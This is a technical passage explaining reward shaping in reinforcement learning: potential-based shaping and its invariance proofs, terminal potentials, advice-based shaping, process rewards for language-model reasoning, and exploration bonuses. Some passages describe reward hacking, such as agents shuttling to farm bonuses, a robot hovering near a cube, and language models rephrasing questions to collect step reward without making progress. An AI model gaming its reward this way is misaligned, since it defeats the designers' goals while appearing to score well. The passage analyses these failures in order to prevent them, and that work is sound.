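The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). The second also contributes +γ²Φ(s₂), which the third cancels, and so on along the chain. Only the two ends survive. If G is the return from the task reward alone, the shaped return is

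G′ = G + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives this version for episodes that stop. If the final potential is zero, the middle term is zero. In an episode that never stops, the middle term approaches zero as N grows if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In both cases G′ = G − Φ(s₀). The agent can't affect Φ(s₀), because the episode starts in s₀ before the agent acts, so every policy's return changes by the same amount.

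The argument works from any state s and any first action a. Averaging over what may happen next gives

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Within a state, shaping lowers the value of every action by the same number and leaves their order alone. For the best policy in the corridor, the values are:

| Cell | Φ | Q right | Q left | Q′ right | Q′ left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.656 |
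| 1 | 0.25 | 0.810 | 0.656 | 0.560 | 0.406 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.900 | 0.729 | 0.400 | 0.229 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.000 | 0.810 | 0.250 | 0.060 |

Klassen derives the same identity by subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation, which defines the optimal Q in terms of the reward and the next state's best Q. The result is the Bellman equation of the shaped task. He also notes that the identity holds for every policy, so a policy that falls 0.05 short of the best shaped return from some state also falls 0.05 short of the best task return from that state. This is reassuring in practice because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

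In another proof, Grześ counts how often a policy is expected to visit each state, with later visits discounted. The agent gains γΦ(s) when it enters state s and loses Φ(s) when it leaves. In the discounted count, entries and departures balance except where episodes begin, so the expected total of the shaping rewards is minus the average potential of the starting states, whatever the policy. If half the episodes in the corridor started in cell 0 and half in cell 2, every policy's average return would fall by 0.25.

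### What the converse claims

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. For any added reward of another form, one can construct transition probabilities and a task reward for which adding it makes the wrong policy best. According to their abstract, any other change to the reward "may yield suboptimal policies" without further assumptions about the task. They count multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant, which is also safe, separately. An added reward of another form may still be harmless in the environment at hand.

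A bonus of 0.2 for each step forward in the corridor doesn't change the best policy, even though it comes from no potential function. If it did come from one, shuttling forever from cell 2 would earn −Φ(2) in shaping rewards by any route, but shuttling through cell 3 earns 0.2 / 0.19 ≈ 1.05 and shuttling through cell 1 earns 0.18 / 0.19 ≈ 0.95. The best policy stays the same because 0.2 is below the threshold of 0.268. If the reward for reaching the goal fell from 1 to 0.5, the threshold would halve to 0.134 and the same bonus would produce an agent that never finishes.

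A penalty of 5 for every move to the left is not potential-based either. It doesn't change the best policy in the corridor, because that policy never moves left. If the goal were at the left end, the penalty would make the best policy one that never reaches it.

A designer who knows the environment thoroughly can therefore safely add some rewards that the potential-based form excludes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) derives the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. But few designers know a real environment as well as they can know one with five cells, and they usually find out which added rewards were harmless only after training. Potential-based rewards preserve the optimal policies even when the designer lacks that knowledge.

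### Where the episode ends

When the guarantee fails, the cause is usually the term γ^N Φ(s_N). Grześ gives an example in which an agent in a state with potential 0 chooses between two exits, one with reward 0 and the other with reward 100. The designer has given the first exit a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10, so the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. The first is larger whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.101. With γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109, so the agent takes the exit with reward 0.

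Setting both final potentials to zero restores the choice between 0 and 100. Leaving out the shaping reward on the final move, as Grześ had suggested in earlier work, isn't enough. He later noticed that the same difference in potential can occur one step before the exits. Suppose the agent passes through a room with potential 1,000 before the worthless exit, or a room with potential 10 before the good one, and γ is still 0.9. If the last move has no shaping reward, the first route earns 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 and the second earns 0.9 × 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 99. If the exits instead have zero potential, the shaping reward on the last move subtracts the room's potential. The first route then earns 900 − 900 = 0 and the second earns 9 + 0.9 × (100 − 10) = 90, which are their true returns.

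Without discounting, giving every exit the same potential would also be safe if every episode eventually ends, because every return would shift by the same constant. With discounting, a positive exit potential favours short episodes and a negative one favours long episodes. Suppose one exit is one move away with a reward of 1, and another is two moves away with a reward of 1.2. With γ = 0.9, the returns are 1 and 1.08, so the farther exit is better. A potential of 10 at both exits and 0 elsewhere changes the returns to 10 and 9.18, which makes the nearer exit better.

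A time limit can also end an episode in a state that is not an exit. Suppose a door in cell 0 of the corridor gives a prize of 0.1 and ends the episode, and the agent has only three moves. It cannot reach cell 4 in time, so it should take the prize. If cell 3 keeps its potential of 0.75 when time runs out, walking there earns 0.9³ × 0.75 ≈ 0.55 and looks much better than the prize. Grześ's rule is to use a potential of zero for whichever state the episode stops in, even if that state has its normal potential when an episode passes through it.

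Algorithms that treat a time limit as an interruption, and add an estimate of what the agent would have earned afterwards, are an exception. If the estimate is correct, it equals the shaped value V(s_N) − Φ(s_N), which already subtracts the last potential, so the final shaping reward must keep the ordinary potential for the two to cancel. This exception applies when the time limit is only a convenience for training, and the usual rule applies when it is part of the task.

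When several agents learn together, the guarantee concerns Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies where no agent can gain by changing only its own. Grześ reports that two groups independently proved that potential-based shaping preserves these equilibria. He then shows that nonzero final potentials can break this guarantee too, using a two-move game whose outcomes are worth 10, −10 or 9 to both players. The first player can always secure the 9, so no equilibrium leads to −10. But if the −10 outcome has a large enough potential when the game ends, such as 30 without discounting, it counts as 20 and an equilibrium leads to it.

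### The discount factor in the shaping reward

The γ in F has to be the one the learning algorithm uses. Leaving it out and rewarding plain progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to the correct shaping reward, so the agent gets a small bonus each time it enters a promising state, even if it has been there many times before.

Whether leaving γ out of F changes the best policy depends on the size of the potentials. Suppose cells 0 to 3 have potentials of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the goal has a potential of 0. Without γ in F, finishing from cell 3 earns 1 − 3 = −2. Shuttling between cells 3 and 2 earns −1, then +1, then −1, and so on, for a return of (−1 + 0.9) / 0.19 ≈ −0.53, so the agent never finishes. With γ included, finishing still earns −2 but shuttling earns −3. With the smaller potentials in steps of 0.25, finishing earns more than shuttling whether or not F includes γ, so that example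 would not have revealed the mistake.

An engineer can also create this mismatch later by changing γ. When the cube-lifting robot got a faster controller, its γ had to rise from 0.99 to 0.999 to keep the same discounting per second. Any shaping reward that used 0.99 would have to be updated to 0.999 too.

### Potentials that change during training

A fixed potential requires the designer to know in advance which states are promising. It may be more practical to estimate Φ while the agent learns, or to take it from a vision-language model that scores camera images. Researchers have also put exploration bonuses into potential-based form to keep them from changing the best policy. The potential of a state may then differ from one visit to the next.

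Earlier proofs assumed that it does not. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, removed this assumption. If the agent is in s at time t and in s′ at time t + 1, the shaping reward becomes

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s),

where each potential is the one in force when the agent arrived in that state. The sum telescopes as before because the amount the agent gives back for a state is the amount it received.

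The program should store a cell's potential when the agent enters and subtract that value when the agent leaves. An easy mistake is to look up both potentials at the end of the step instead. Suppose the agent enters cell 2 when the cell's potential is 0.5, and an update lowers this to 0.4 before the agent moves on. The program should subtract 0.5. If it subtracts the current 0.4, the agent keeps 0.1 of reward that no later step will cancel.

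Even when changes in the potential are tracked correctly, they shift the shaped values Q − Φₜ, so the learner's old estimates become outdated. A fixed potential avoids this problem. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for some learners, a fixed potential has the same effect as different starting Q-values. Müller and Kudenko (2025) note that this equivalence does not hold for changing potentials.

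Modern training programs also reuse old transitions, learn from their own value estimates and rescale rewards during training. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) examines when the guarantees still hold under these practices. He lists how the speed of adaptation relates to the stability of the learner as an unresolved problem.

### Advice about actions

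A potential on states can tell the agent that cell 3 is a good place to be, but often an expert would rather say "go right here". Eric Wiewiora and two colleagues extended shaping to this case in 2003 by giving potentials to pairs of states and actions:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the action the agent takes next. The same cancellation now gives Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a). What shaping subtracts differs between actions, so the action with the largest Q′ need not be the best one. The agent has to add the potential back and choose the action with the largest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

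If the agent doesn't add the potentials back when it chooses an action, good advice can lead it to the wrong one. In cell 3 of the corridor, the true values are 1 for going right and 0.81 for going left. Suppose the expert's advice to go right is a potential of 0.5 for right and 0 for left. Shaping subtracts these potentials from the learned values, leaving 0.5 for right and 0.81 for left, so an agent that compares only the learned values goes left. With the potentials added back, it compares 1 with 0.81 and goes right. Adding them back also lets the agent follow the advice from its first step, when all the learned values are still zero.

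This still requires the expert to think in potentials. Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to remove that requirement in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015). The expert supplies any bounded advice reward A(s, a), such as 1 for every move right or down in a grid whose goal is at the bottom right. While the agent learns Q, the program learns a second value function Φ from the reward −A. Once this has settled, it satisfies on average

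Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′).

Rearranging the terms gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a). The left side is the shaping reward and the right side is the expert's advice, so the agent receives the advice itself in potential-based form. Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that the agent would need to add back only the initial potential Φ₀. If that were so, a program that starts Φ at zero would have nothing to add back, and any advice would leave the best policy unchanged.

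That claim seems doubtful given the converse that Ng and colleagues had proved. An agent that receives an arbitrary extra reward and maximises the total can learn the wrong policy. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, located the error in the claim's proof. At time t the shaped value is Q(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a), which uses the current potential rather than the initial one, so starting Φ at zero removes the distortion only for the first state and action.

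The test used a two-by-two grid with a reward of 1 at the goal, γ = 0.3, and an expert who gave 1 for every move away from the goal. An agent next to the goal can earn 1 by finishing. If it steps away and back forever, it collects the expert's 1 on every second move, for a discounted total of 1 / (1 − 0.3²) ≈ 1.10. The learner was Sarsa, an algorithm that updates each Q value using the reward and the Q value of the action it takes next. In averages over 50 runs, Sarsa without advice learned the shortest route, but the 2015 method did not, even when the agent began with more random exploration. The original tests had used only helpful advice, so they could not have exposed the problem.

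Adding back the current potential let the agent find the shortest route despite the harmful expert. With an expert who rewarded moves towards the goal, the agent also found the route, but more slowly than an agent with no advice, even though the advice was meant to speed up learning. Behboudian and colleagues attribute this to a delay between the estimates of the shaped value and the potential. The program learns Φ from −A, so the potential of a recommended action keeps falling while the advice accumulates. Suppose the potential was −0.2 when the agent last learned from that action, which raised the shaped value by 0.2, and has since dropped to −0.5. The shaped value plus the current potential is then −0.3, while the sum for an action the expert never mentioned stays at 0. The agent avoids the recommended action until the estimates catch up.

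Their own solution, policy invariant explicit shaping, leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the task reward only and learns Φ separately from the advice, as before. When it wants the best action, it picks the one with the largest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

Φ adds up −A, so subtracting it favours the recommended actions. The weight ξ starts at 1 and drops by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. The advice then has no influence, and the agent continues as an ordinary learner.

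This method found the shortest route in the small grid even with the harmful expert. With helpful advice, it learned slightly faster than plain Sarsa in the small grid, and the advantage was clearer in a 20-by-20 grid and a task of balancing a pole on a cart. But Behboudian and colleagues chose C to suit the advice. In the small grid, the best value they tried was 5 episodes for the harmful expert and 50 for the helpful one. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is has to guess C, and a slow fade with bad advice wastes training time. The guarantee also requires enough training and exploration after the fade for the agent to correct any bad habits.

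### What the theorem does not promise

The theorem concerns the best policy, which an agent may be far from learning when training stops. Suppose someone enters the corridor's potentials backwards, with 0.75 for cell 0 and 0 for cell 3. A first step to the right then earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.3, while pushing against the left wall earns only −0.075. The best policy is still to go right, but an agent whose estimates start at zero will at first learn to go left. Even a sensible potential may not help. Müller and Kudenko found that the benefit of shaping depends on the initial Q-values and the task's own rewards.

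The theorem also takes the task reward as given. If R already contains the faulty bonus of 0.3 for each step forward, shuttling from cell 3 earns a return about 0.12 higher than finishing. Adding shaping rewards based on the potentials 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 lowers both returns by 0.75, so shuttling still wins by the same margin.

This helps a designer decide which terms belong in the potential and which belong in R. The reward for lifting the cube gave the robot up to 0.1 on every step for having its gripper near the cube. A robot that hovered there for the full ten seconds would collect a discounted return of about 8.7 without lifting anything. If the terms for reaching and lifting become the potential, hovering earns almost nothing overall, and R can consist of a single reward for completing a two-second hold. The penalty for exceeding the grip limit of 20 newtons has to be part of R. If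 it were in the potential, the robot would lose some reward as it squeezed too hard and recover it, allowing for discounting, when it let go or the episode ended.

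## How progress rewards speed up learning, and when they do not

Since potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, it can only help by giving the agent useful feedback sooner. In the corridor, a good potential gives the agent that feedback after its first move to the right instead of its fourth.

### When the next reward is enough

The ideal potential is the best value function itself, as Ng, Harada and Russell suggested. In the corridor, that means 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for cells 0 to 3, and 0 for the goal. A move right from cell 2 then earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and a move left earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. In cell 3, finishing earns 1 − 1 = 0 and turning back earns −0.19. The best move always earns 0 and any worse move earns less, so the agent can find the right action by comparing the next rewards and ignoring everything after them. (If moves have random results, this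 holds on average.)

A designer who knows the best value function has already solved the task, but cruder potentials can do nearly as well. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, describe a task by its reward horizon, the number of moves the agent must look ahead, from any state the best policy visits, to identify the best first move. They also require that the returns are not too noisy compared with the gap between the best policy and other policies.

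The corridor has a reward horizon of 4 without shaping. A potential of 0.5 in cells 2 and 3 and 0 elsewhere reduces it to 2, because two moves right from cell 0 earn 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405. The potentials 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 reduce it to 1, the same as the exact value function. Four moves allow 16 sequences of left and right, two allow 4, and one allows 2. Laud and DeJong proved that a simple algorithm can learn a near-optimal policy in a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the reward horizon and depends on the number of states a good policy visits, not on the total number of states.

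They also tested the idea with ordinary Q-learning on a simulated two-legged walker that took about 30 actions per episode. They used the same shaping function throughout and varied only the delay, giving the shaping reward after every action or as an average after every 5 or 15 actions. The walker first averaged 11 metres after 1,400 episodes with feedback on every action, 2,700 with feedback every 5 actions, 4,500 with feedback every 15, and 7,000 with no shaping. This isolates the effect of timing, but only on one task and with a shaping function they already knew to be good.

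### Shaping as a head start

An agent that stores its Q values in a table can get the same effect as potential-based rewards more simply, by adding Φ(s) to every initial Q value. Wiewiora showed that a Q-learner initialized this way, without the extra rewards, makes exactly the same updates as one that receives them, given the same experiences.

Suppose the potentials are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the learning rate is 0.5, and both agents move from cell 1 to cell 2. The shaped agent's estimates start at zero and it receives a reward of 0.2, so its error is 0.2 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0.2 and its estimate rises by 0.1. The other agent receives no reward, but its estimates start at 0.25 in cell 1 and 0.5 in cell 2, so its error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.2 and its estimate also rises by 0.1. The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so both agents make the same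 choices under any rule that depends only on the differences between Q values. The result extends to Sarsa and related methods.

A fixed potential therefore gives a table-based learner only a set of initial guesses. Good guesses reduce the experience the agent needs, but it has to unlearn bad ones. If the potential is based on the straight-line distance to a goal behind a wall, the agent starts out estimating that the spot in front of the wall is nearly as good as the goal. It has to visit that spot repeatedly before its estimates fall far enough that it chooses a detour.

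The equivalence need not hold for a neural network. Updating the network for one state also changes its estimates for others, so the starting value chosen for a state may be lost before the agent reaches that state. With shaping, the agent still receives the extra reward whenever it makes the relevant move. Adding a term to the reward is also much easier than making a network start with chosen values in every state. Wiewiora expected shaping to remain useful for agents with continuous states or a restricted representation of states.

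### Why the level of the potential matters

Adding a constant to the potential of every nonterminal state doesn't change the best policy, but it can determine whether the agent finds that policy in a reasonable time. Suppose the potential Φ is minus the distance to the goal, so that cells 0 to 3 have potentials of −4, −3, −2 and −1. A move right from cell 0 earns 0.9 × (−3) + 4 = 1.3. But pushing against the left wall also earns a positive reward, 0.9 × (−4) + 4 = 0.4, so an agent whose estimates start at zero will raise its estimate for that action too.

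If the agent's first move is left, into the wall, it will keep pushing left. With a learning rate of 0.1 and random actions on 5% of moves, it tries going right about once in 40 moves. After 40 pushes, its estimate for pushing the wall is about 1.3, while one successful move right raises its estimate for going right to only 0.13. The agent will eventually leave the wall, but it will waste many moves first.

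Adding 4 to the potentials of cells 0 to 3 fixes this, because pushing against the wall then earns 0. But finishing from cell 3 now earns 1 − 3 = −2, so the first success makes the goal look bad. Dividing the new potentials by 4 gives 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which avoid both problems.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, give a general rule for this. If all estimates start at Q₀, the first update raises an action's estimate exactly when

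shaped reward > (1 − γ)Q₀.

Moves to a higher potential should earn more than this threshold, and other moves should not. Even the ideal potential can fail this test. With Q₀ = −1 in the corridor, the threshold is −0.1, but pushing against the wall in cell 0 earns −0.073, so the estimated value of that action rises and the agent repeats it. In a 25-by-25 grid with the ideal potential, Müller and Kudenko found that agents with Q₀ = −1 or +1 did not settle on a good policy within 100,000 steps, while agents with Q₀ = 0 learned quickly but took longer to become reliable.

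They propose to shift the potential rather than the starting estimates. If r is the ordinary reward for a step, the new potential of every nonterminal state is

Φ(s) + b/(γ − 1), with b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r.

This adds b to the reward for every move that doesn't end the episode. For example, if every move in the corridor carries a penalty of 1 and the estimates start at zero, then b = 1 and the potentials drop by 10. The move from cell 0 to cell 1 earns −1 + 0.225 + 1 = 0.225, as it would without the penalty.

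The drawback appears at the end of the episode, where the potential has to be zero. Finishing from cell 3 now earns −1 + 9.25 = 8.25, but running out of time in cell 0 earns −1 + 10 = 9. The best policy does not change, but an inexperienced agent may learn to run out of time instead of finishing.

In Grid World tests where only the goal gave a reward, agents with the matching shift found the best policy, but agents with any other shift tested did not find it within 250,000 steps. When each step gave a reward of −1, the matching shift again worked best, but agents learned very quickly in some runs and in others got stuck returning to a place where an earlier episode had timed out.

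They also tested the shift on two standard control tasks, using a neural network as the learner. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole and earns 1 per step, the potential was higher the more upright the pole stood. Shaping helped when b was zero or negative, but agents with positive b hardly learned. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill and each step costs 1, the potential was the car's speed. Agents solved the task reliably only with b = 0 or b = 1. They did best with b = 1, the value the formula gives if Q₀ is about zero. The exact value of b hardly mattered in Cart Pole, so with neural networks, getting the direction of the shift right is probably more important than matching the initial estimates precisely.

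Discounting causes another problem for potentials that rise smoothly. With γ = 0.99, a robot that raises its potential from 0.9 to 0.905 receives 0.99 × 0.905 − 0.9 ≈ −0.004, so it is penalized for making progress. A robot that acts 20 times a second makes many such small improvements. Müller and Kudenko use potentials that grow exponentially. If such a potential is shifted by the right constant, the smallest improvement that earns a positive reward is the same everywhere.

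### How much experience can shaping save?

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, proved a bound on how much prior knowledge speeds up learning for one algorithm. The designer supplies an estimate Ṽ of the best value function, and the true value must never exceed β times the estimate. The algorithm gives a bonus of roughly Ṽ/√N to an action it has tried N times, and it caps its own value estimate for each state at βṼ. It doesn't add a potential-based reward, so the bound is only indirect evidence about ordinary shaping.

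The cap lets the agent skip parts of the environment. Suppose the best return from a junction is 0.9, and one branch gives no immediate reward and leads to a state with an estimate of 0.5. If β = 1.5, that branch can be worth at most 0.75, so the agent soon stops taking it and never explores what lies beyond. If β = 1.9, the cap is 0.95, which is above 0.9, so the agent has to keep checking the branch.

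The bound concerns regret, the total return lost over T episodes compared with following the best policy from the start. Leaving out logarithms, its main term is proportional to

H · β · Ṽmax · √(S · A · T),

where H is the episode length, Ṽmax is the largest estimate, A is the number of actions, and S is the number of states the estimate cannot rule out. If the estimate rules out half the states, the agent can reach the same average loss per episode in half as many episodes, as far as this term is concerned. Another term grows only logarithmically with T, but it becomes large when the useless branches are almost good enough to keep. The proof also assumes a finite table of states, a known reward between 0 and 1 per step, and episodes of fixed length.

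In Gupta and colleagues' maze simulations, the gain was large when the agent started in the middle of a long corridor with the goal on one side, because the estimate eliminated the other side. The gain was much smaller in a corridor that led only towards the goal. Very inaccurate estimates slowed learning, especially where few routes led to the goal. However, the researchers made their estimates by multiplying the true best values by random factors, and a designer's errors are rarely so evenly spread. For example, someone who forgets about a wall will misjudge every state behind it in the same direction.

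### Where potentials come from

Distance is the easiest progress measure to obtain, and it works well unless something blocks the direct route. For the cube-lifting robot, the distance from gripper to cube is a sensible potential for reaching the cube, but it contains no information about how to grip it.

Subgoals can guide the agent through more of the task. The designer can give each stage of a reward machine a higher potential than the one before, such as 0.3 once the robot has gripped the cube and 0.6 once it has lifted it. Müller and Kudenko list methods that derive potentials from reward machines or temporal logic formulas. But the potential is constant within a stage, so the agent still has to reach the next stage without its guidance, and the reward horizon is as long as the longest stage.

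A designer can also solve an easier version of the task and use its value function as the potential. For example, one could compute how long the robot would need if cubes never slipped, which accounts for obstacles that a distance would miss. This potential will be too high for fast, loose grips because the easier version leaves out slipping.

Demonstrations are useful when an expert can do the task but not describe it. *Perceptual Values from Observation* (2019) learns a value function from observations without recorded actions and uses it as a potential. Using the learned values directly as the agent's estimates of future reward would be riskier, because an agent that maximises a wrong value function can get stuck. However, demonstrations cover only the states the expert visited, and an agent early in training spends most of its time in other states.

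Shaping can also use the agent's own value estimates, which requires no expert. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) set Φ(s) to η times the agent's current estimate of the optimal value of s, where η is a constant the designer chooses. The change takes one line of code. They tested it on 40 Atari games, trying six positive values of η in each game and keeping the best. Shaping raised scores by more than 10% in 21 games and more than doubled them in 5, but lowered them in 6.

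These gains are probably somewhat inflated, since choosing the best of six settings favours lucky runs. Adamczyk and colleagues proved convergence only for η between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). With the γ of 0.99 they used, that upper limit is about 0.005, but the best overall value was around 2, well outside the range the proof covers. They also show that for the simplest kind of value learning, their method is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by the same number. Their Atari agents used a more complicated update, but it would still be worth checking how much of the gain comes from faster updates. The method also can't supply knowledge the agent lacks. In the task with 20 two-way choices, value estimates that start at zero stay at zero until the first success, and so does the potential.

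### Step rewards for reasoning

Solving a mathematics problem in writing is a similar task for a language model. The state is the problem plus the steps written so far, the action is the next step, and the outcome reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A process reward also scores the steps in between. One natural choice is to reward each step by how much it changes the chance of reaching a correct answer. If four steps take this chance from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, their rewards are 0.2, 0, −0.4 and −0.1. The first step earns a positive reward even though the final answer is wrong.

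In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) found that the usefulness of step rewards depends heavily on which model's chance of success is used to calculate them. Using the chance of the model in training adds nothing, because the standard learning method already estimates how much each step improves that chance. They therefore measure progress with another model, the prover, which completes the solution from each point. A prover cannot distinguish good steps from bad if it is so weak that it always fails or so strong that it always succeeds.

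For example, suppose a step raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds from 0.1 to 0.3. A prover that makes four attempts, and succeeds if any of them is correct, has a 0.34 chance of success before the step and a 0.76 chance after it, a difference of 0.42. With 32 attempts, the chances are 0.97 and almost 1, a difference of only about 0.03.

Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Models trained with both step and outcome rewards were over 7% more accurate than models trained with outcome rewards alone, and needed about a sixth as much training data to match their accuracy. For both models, the better of the two provers was the 2-billion-parameter starting model, which the trained models soon overtook. The researchers also tried rewarding the strong prover's chance of success instead of the change in that chance. The resulting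 models merely rephrased the question, which keeps a strong prover's chance high at every step, so they collected reward without making progress, like the robot hovering near the cube.

Setlur and colleagues' method uses a potential but lacks the invariance guarantee. If each step also received credit for all later changes, the changes would add up to the final outcome minus the prover's chance of success before that step, and training would proceed, in expectation, as it does with outcome rewards alone. Their method instead credits each step only for its own change, which provides the extra guidance but also means that a prover that favors the wrong steps can mislead the model. Their theory therefore requires a prover that does not disagree too strongly with the model being trained.

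DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, is the best-known evidence against step rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that its developers needed no process reward model, since checking answers and their format was enough for long chains of reasoning to emerge. This is consistent with the Gemma results because R1 started as a much larger model that could already solve some of the problems, so it received outcome rewards from the beginning. Step rewards might still have saved training time.

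Outcome rewards may also contain information about individual steps. GRPO, the training method used for R1, samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group average. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) proves that this amounts to rewarding steps whenever some of the answers begin identically, and finds that they often do. Suppose four of eight answers share a first step, and three of those four are correct, but only one of the other four is. The group average is 0.5, so the shared step receives an average credit of 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. The paper also identifies a flaw in how GRPO weights these step rewards, which can hinder learning.

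The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a learned scorer favours steps that merely look plausible, the model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. It also gives a common formula that sets the reward for a step to the logarithm of the estimated probability that the step is correct. Under this formula, ten steps that are each 90% likely to be correct earn −1.05 in total, while five such steps earn −0.53. This creates an incentive to skip steps, much as a penalty per move creates an incentive for a robot to end the episode early.

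Some recent work therefore tries to keep the reliability of checked answers. *VeriGate* (2026) studies how to add step scores to GRPO without giving up the verified outcome, and *ConsensusBench* (2026) splits the outcome into intermediate results that a program can also check.

Using a step score as a potential can still change the best policy if the potential isn't zero at the end of the response. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a model's rating of the reasoning as Φ, and the terms cancel until only the rating of the finished response remains. The paper claims that this leaves the best policy unchanged, but the remaining rating isn't zero, so it acts as an ordinary bonus. In general, a large enough bonus can make a well-rated wrong answer earn more reward than a poorly rated correct one.

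Estimating progress also takes a lot of computation. Running 16 trial completions after each of ten steps adds 160 completions for one solution, so Setlur and colleagues trained a model to predict the result. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out that a physical robot cannot return to the same half-finished grip 16 times, whereas a language model can restart from any sentence. The paper proposes a different form of step reward that avoids these restarts, and reports better results than with the forms developed for language models.

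## Rewarding exploration

A progress reward needs a person or a model that can identify promising states. Sometimes neither is available, but the designer still knows that the agent has to reach states it has never visited. The designer can then supplement the task reward with an exploration bonus for each state that is new or poorly understood.

The standard test for such bonuses is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps, keys and locked doors. Reaching the first key takes about 70 decisions, according to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026). *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent acting at random finds that key once every few hundred thousand steps.

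### When novelty is a useful guide

Suppose an agent must make 20 correct two-way choices in a row to open a lock, and a wrong choice sends it back to the start. An agent that chooses at random needs about 2.1 million moves on average. An agent that seeks out actions it has not yet tried makes each mistake at most once, so it needs at most 230 moves, even though it isn't told which choices are right.

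A novelty bonus would not have helped in the earlier task, where the agent makes 20 choices and learns only at the end whether they were right. If the state is just how many choices the agent has made, it has seen every state after one episode. If the state includes the choices themselves, there are over a million final states, all equally new. Exploration bonuses are worth trying when progress leads to states that look different from those reached by mistakes, such as a new room in a game.

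### Counting visits

The simplest bonus is β/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited the state (or tried that action in it) and β is a constant. With β = 0.1, the bonus is 0.1 on the first visit, 0.05 on the fourth and 0.01 on the hundredth.

The bonus uses a square root because the error in an average of N samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus tracks how wrong the agent's estimate may still be. Strehl and Littman used a bonus of this form in 2008 in an algorithm with a proven limit on how much return the agent loses while learning. A bonus of β/N fades faster. With β = 0.1, it adds up to about 0.52 over 100 visits, compared with 1.86 for β/√N. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Kolter and Ng that β/N fades too fast for a guarantee like Strehl and Littman's.

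Counts are of little use when states hardly ever repeat. In a video game, one moved pixel makes a new screen, so nearly every count would be zero. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count, which they get from a density model, a program that estimates how probable each screen is given the screens seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability just afterwards. If the model were counting, these would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1) for some total n. Solving for N gives

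N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

Suppose training a model once on a screen raises the probability it assigns to that screen from 0.02 to 0.0297. The pseudo-count is 0.02 × 0.9703 / 0.0097, or about 2. If the probability had risen only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count would be about 196, because a model that hardly changes must have already been trained on many similar screens. Counting similar screens is useful because even a screen that has never appeared before can have a high pseudo-count.

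The pseudo-count bonus was 0.05/√(N + 0.01), where N is the pseudo-count. It starts at 0.5 and drops to about 0.05 once N reaches 1. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with this bonus regularly got through 15 rooms after 50 million frames, and one run settled at a score of 6,600. Most published agents at the time scored close to zero. The gain was smaller across 60 Atari games, where adding the bonus to another learning algorithm reduced the number of games in which the agent failed to do clearly better than chance from 15 to 10.

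*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) replaced the simple image model with a much stronger one. As the paper explains, the theory requires the density model to learn more and more slowly. Otherwise each new observation would keep changing the probabilities by the same amount, and the pseudo-count would stop growing.

### Rewarding prediction errors

Another way to detect novelty is to train a network to predict something about each state and use its error as the bonus. Networks usually predict worse on inputs unlike those they were trained on. One obvious choice is to predict the next observation from the current one and the action. Deepak Pathak and colleagues used a bonus of this type in 2017.

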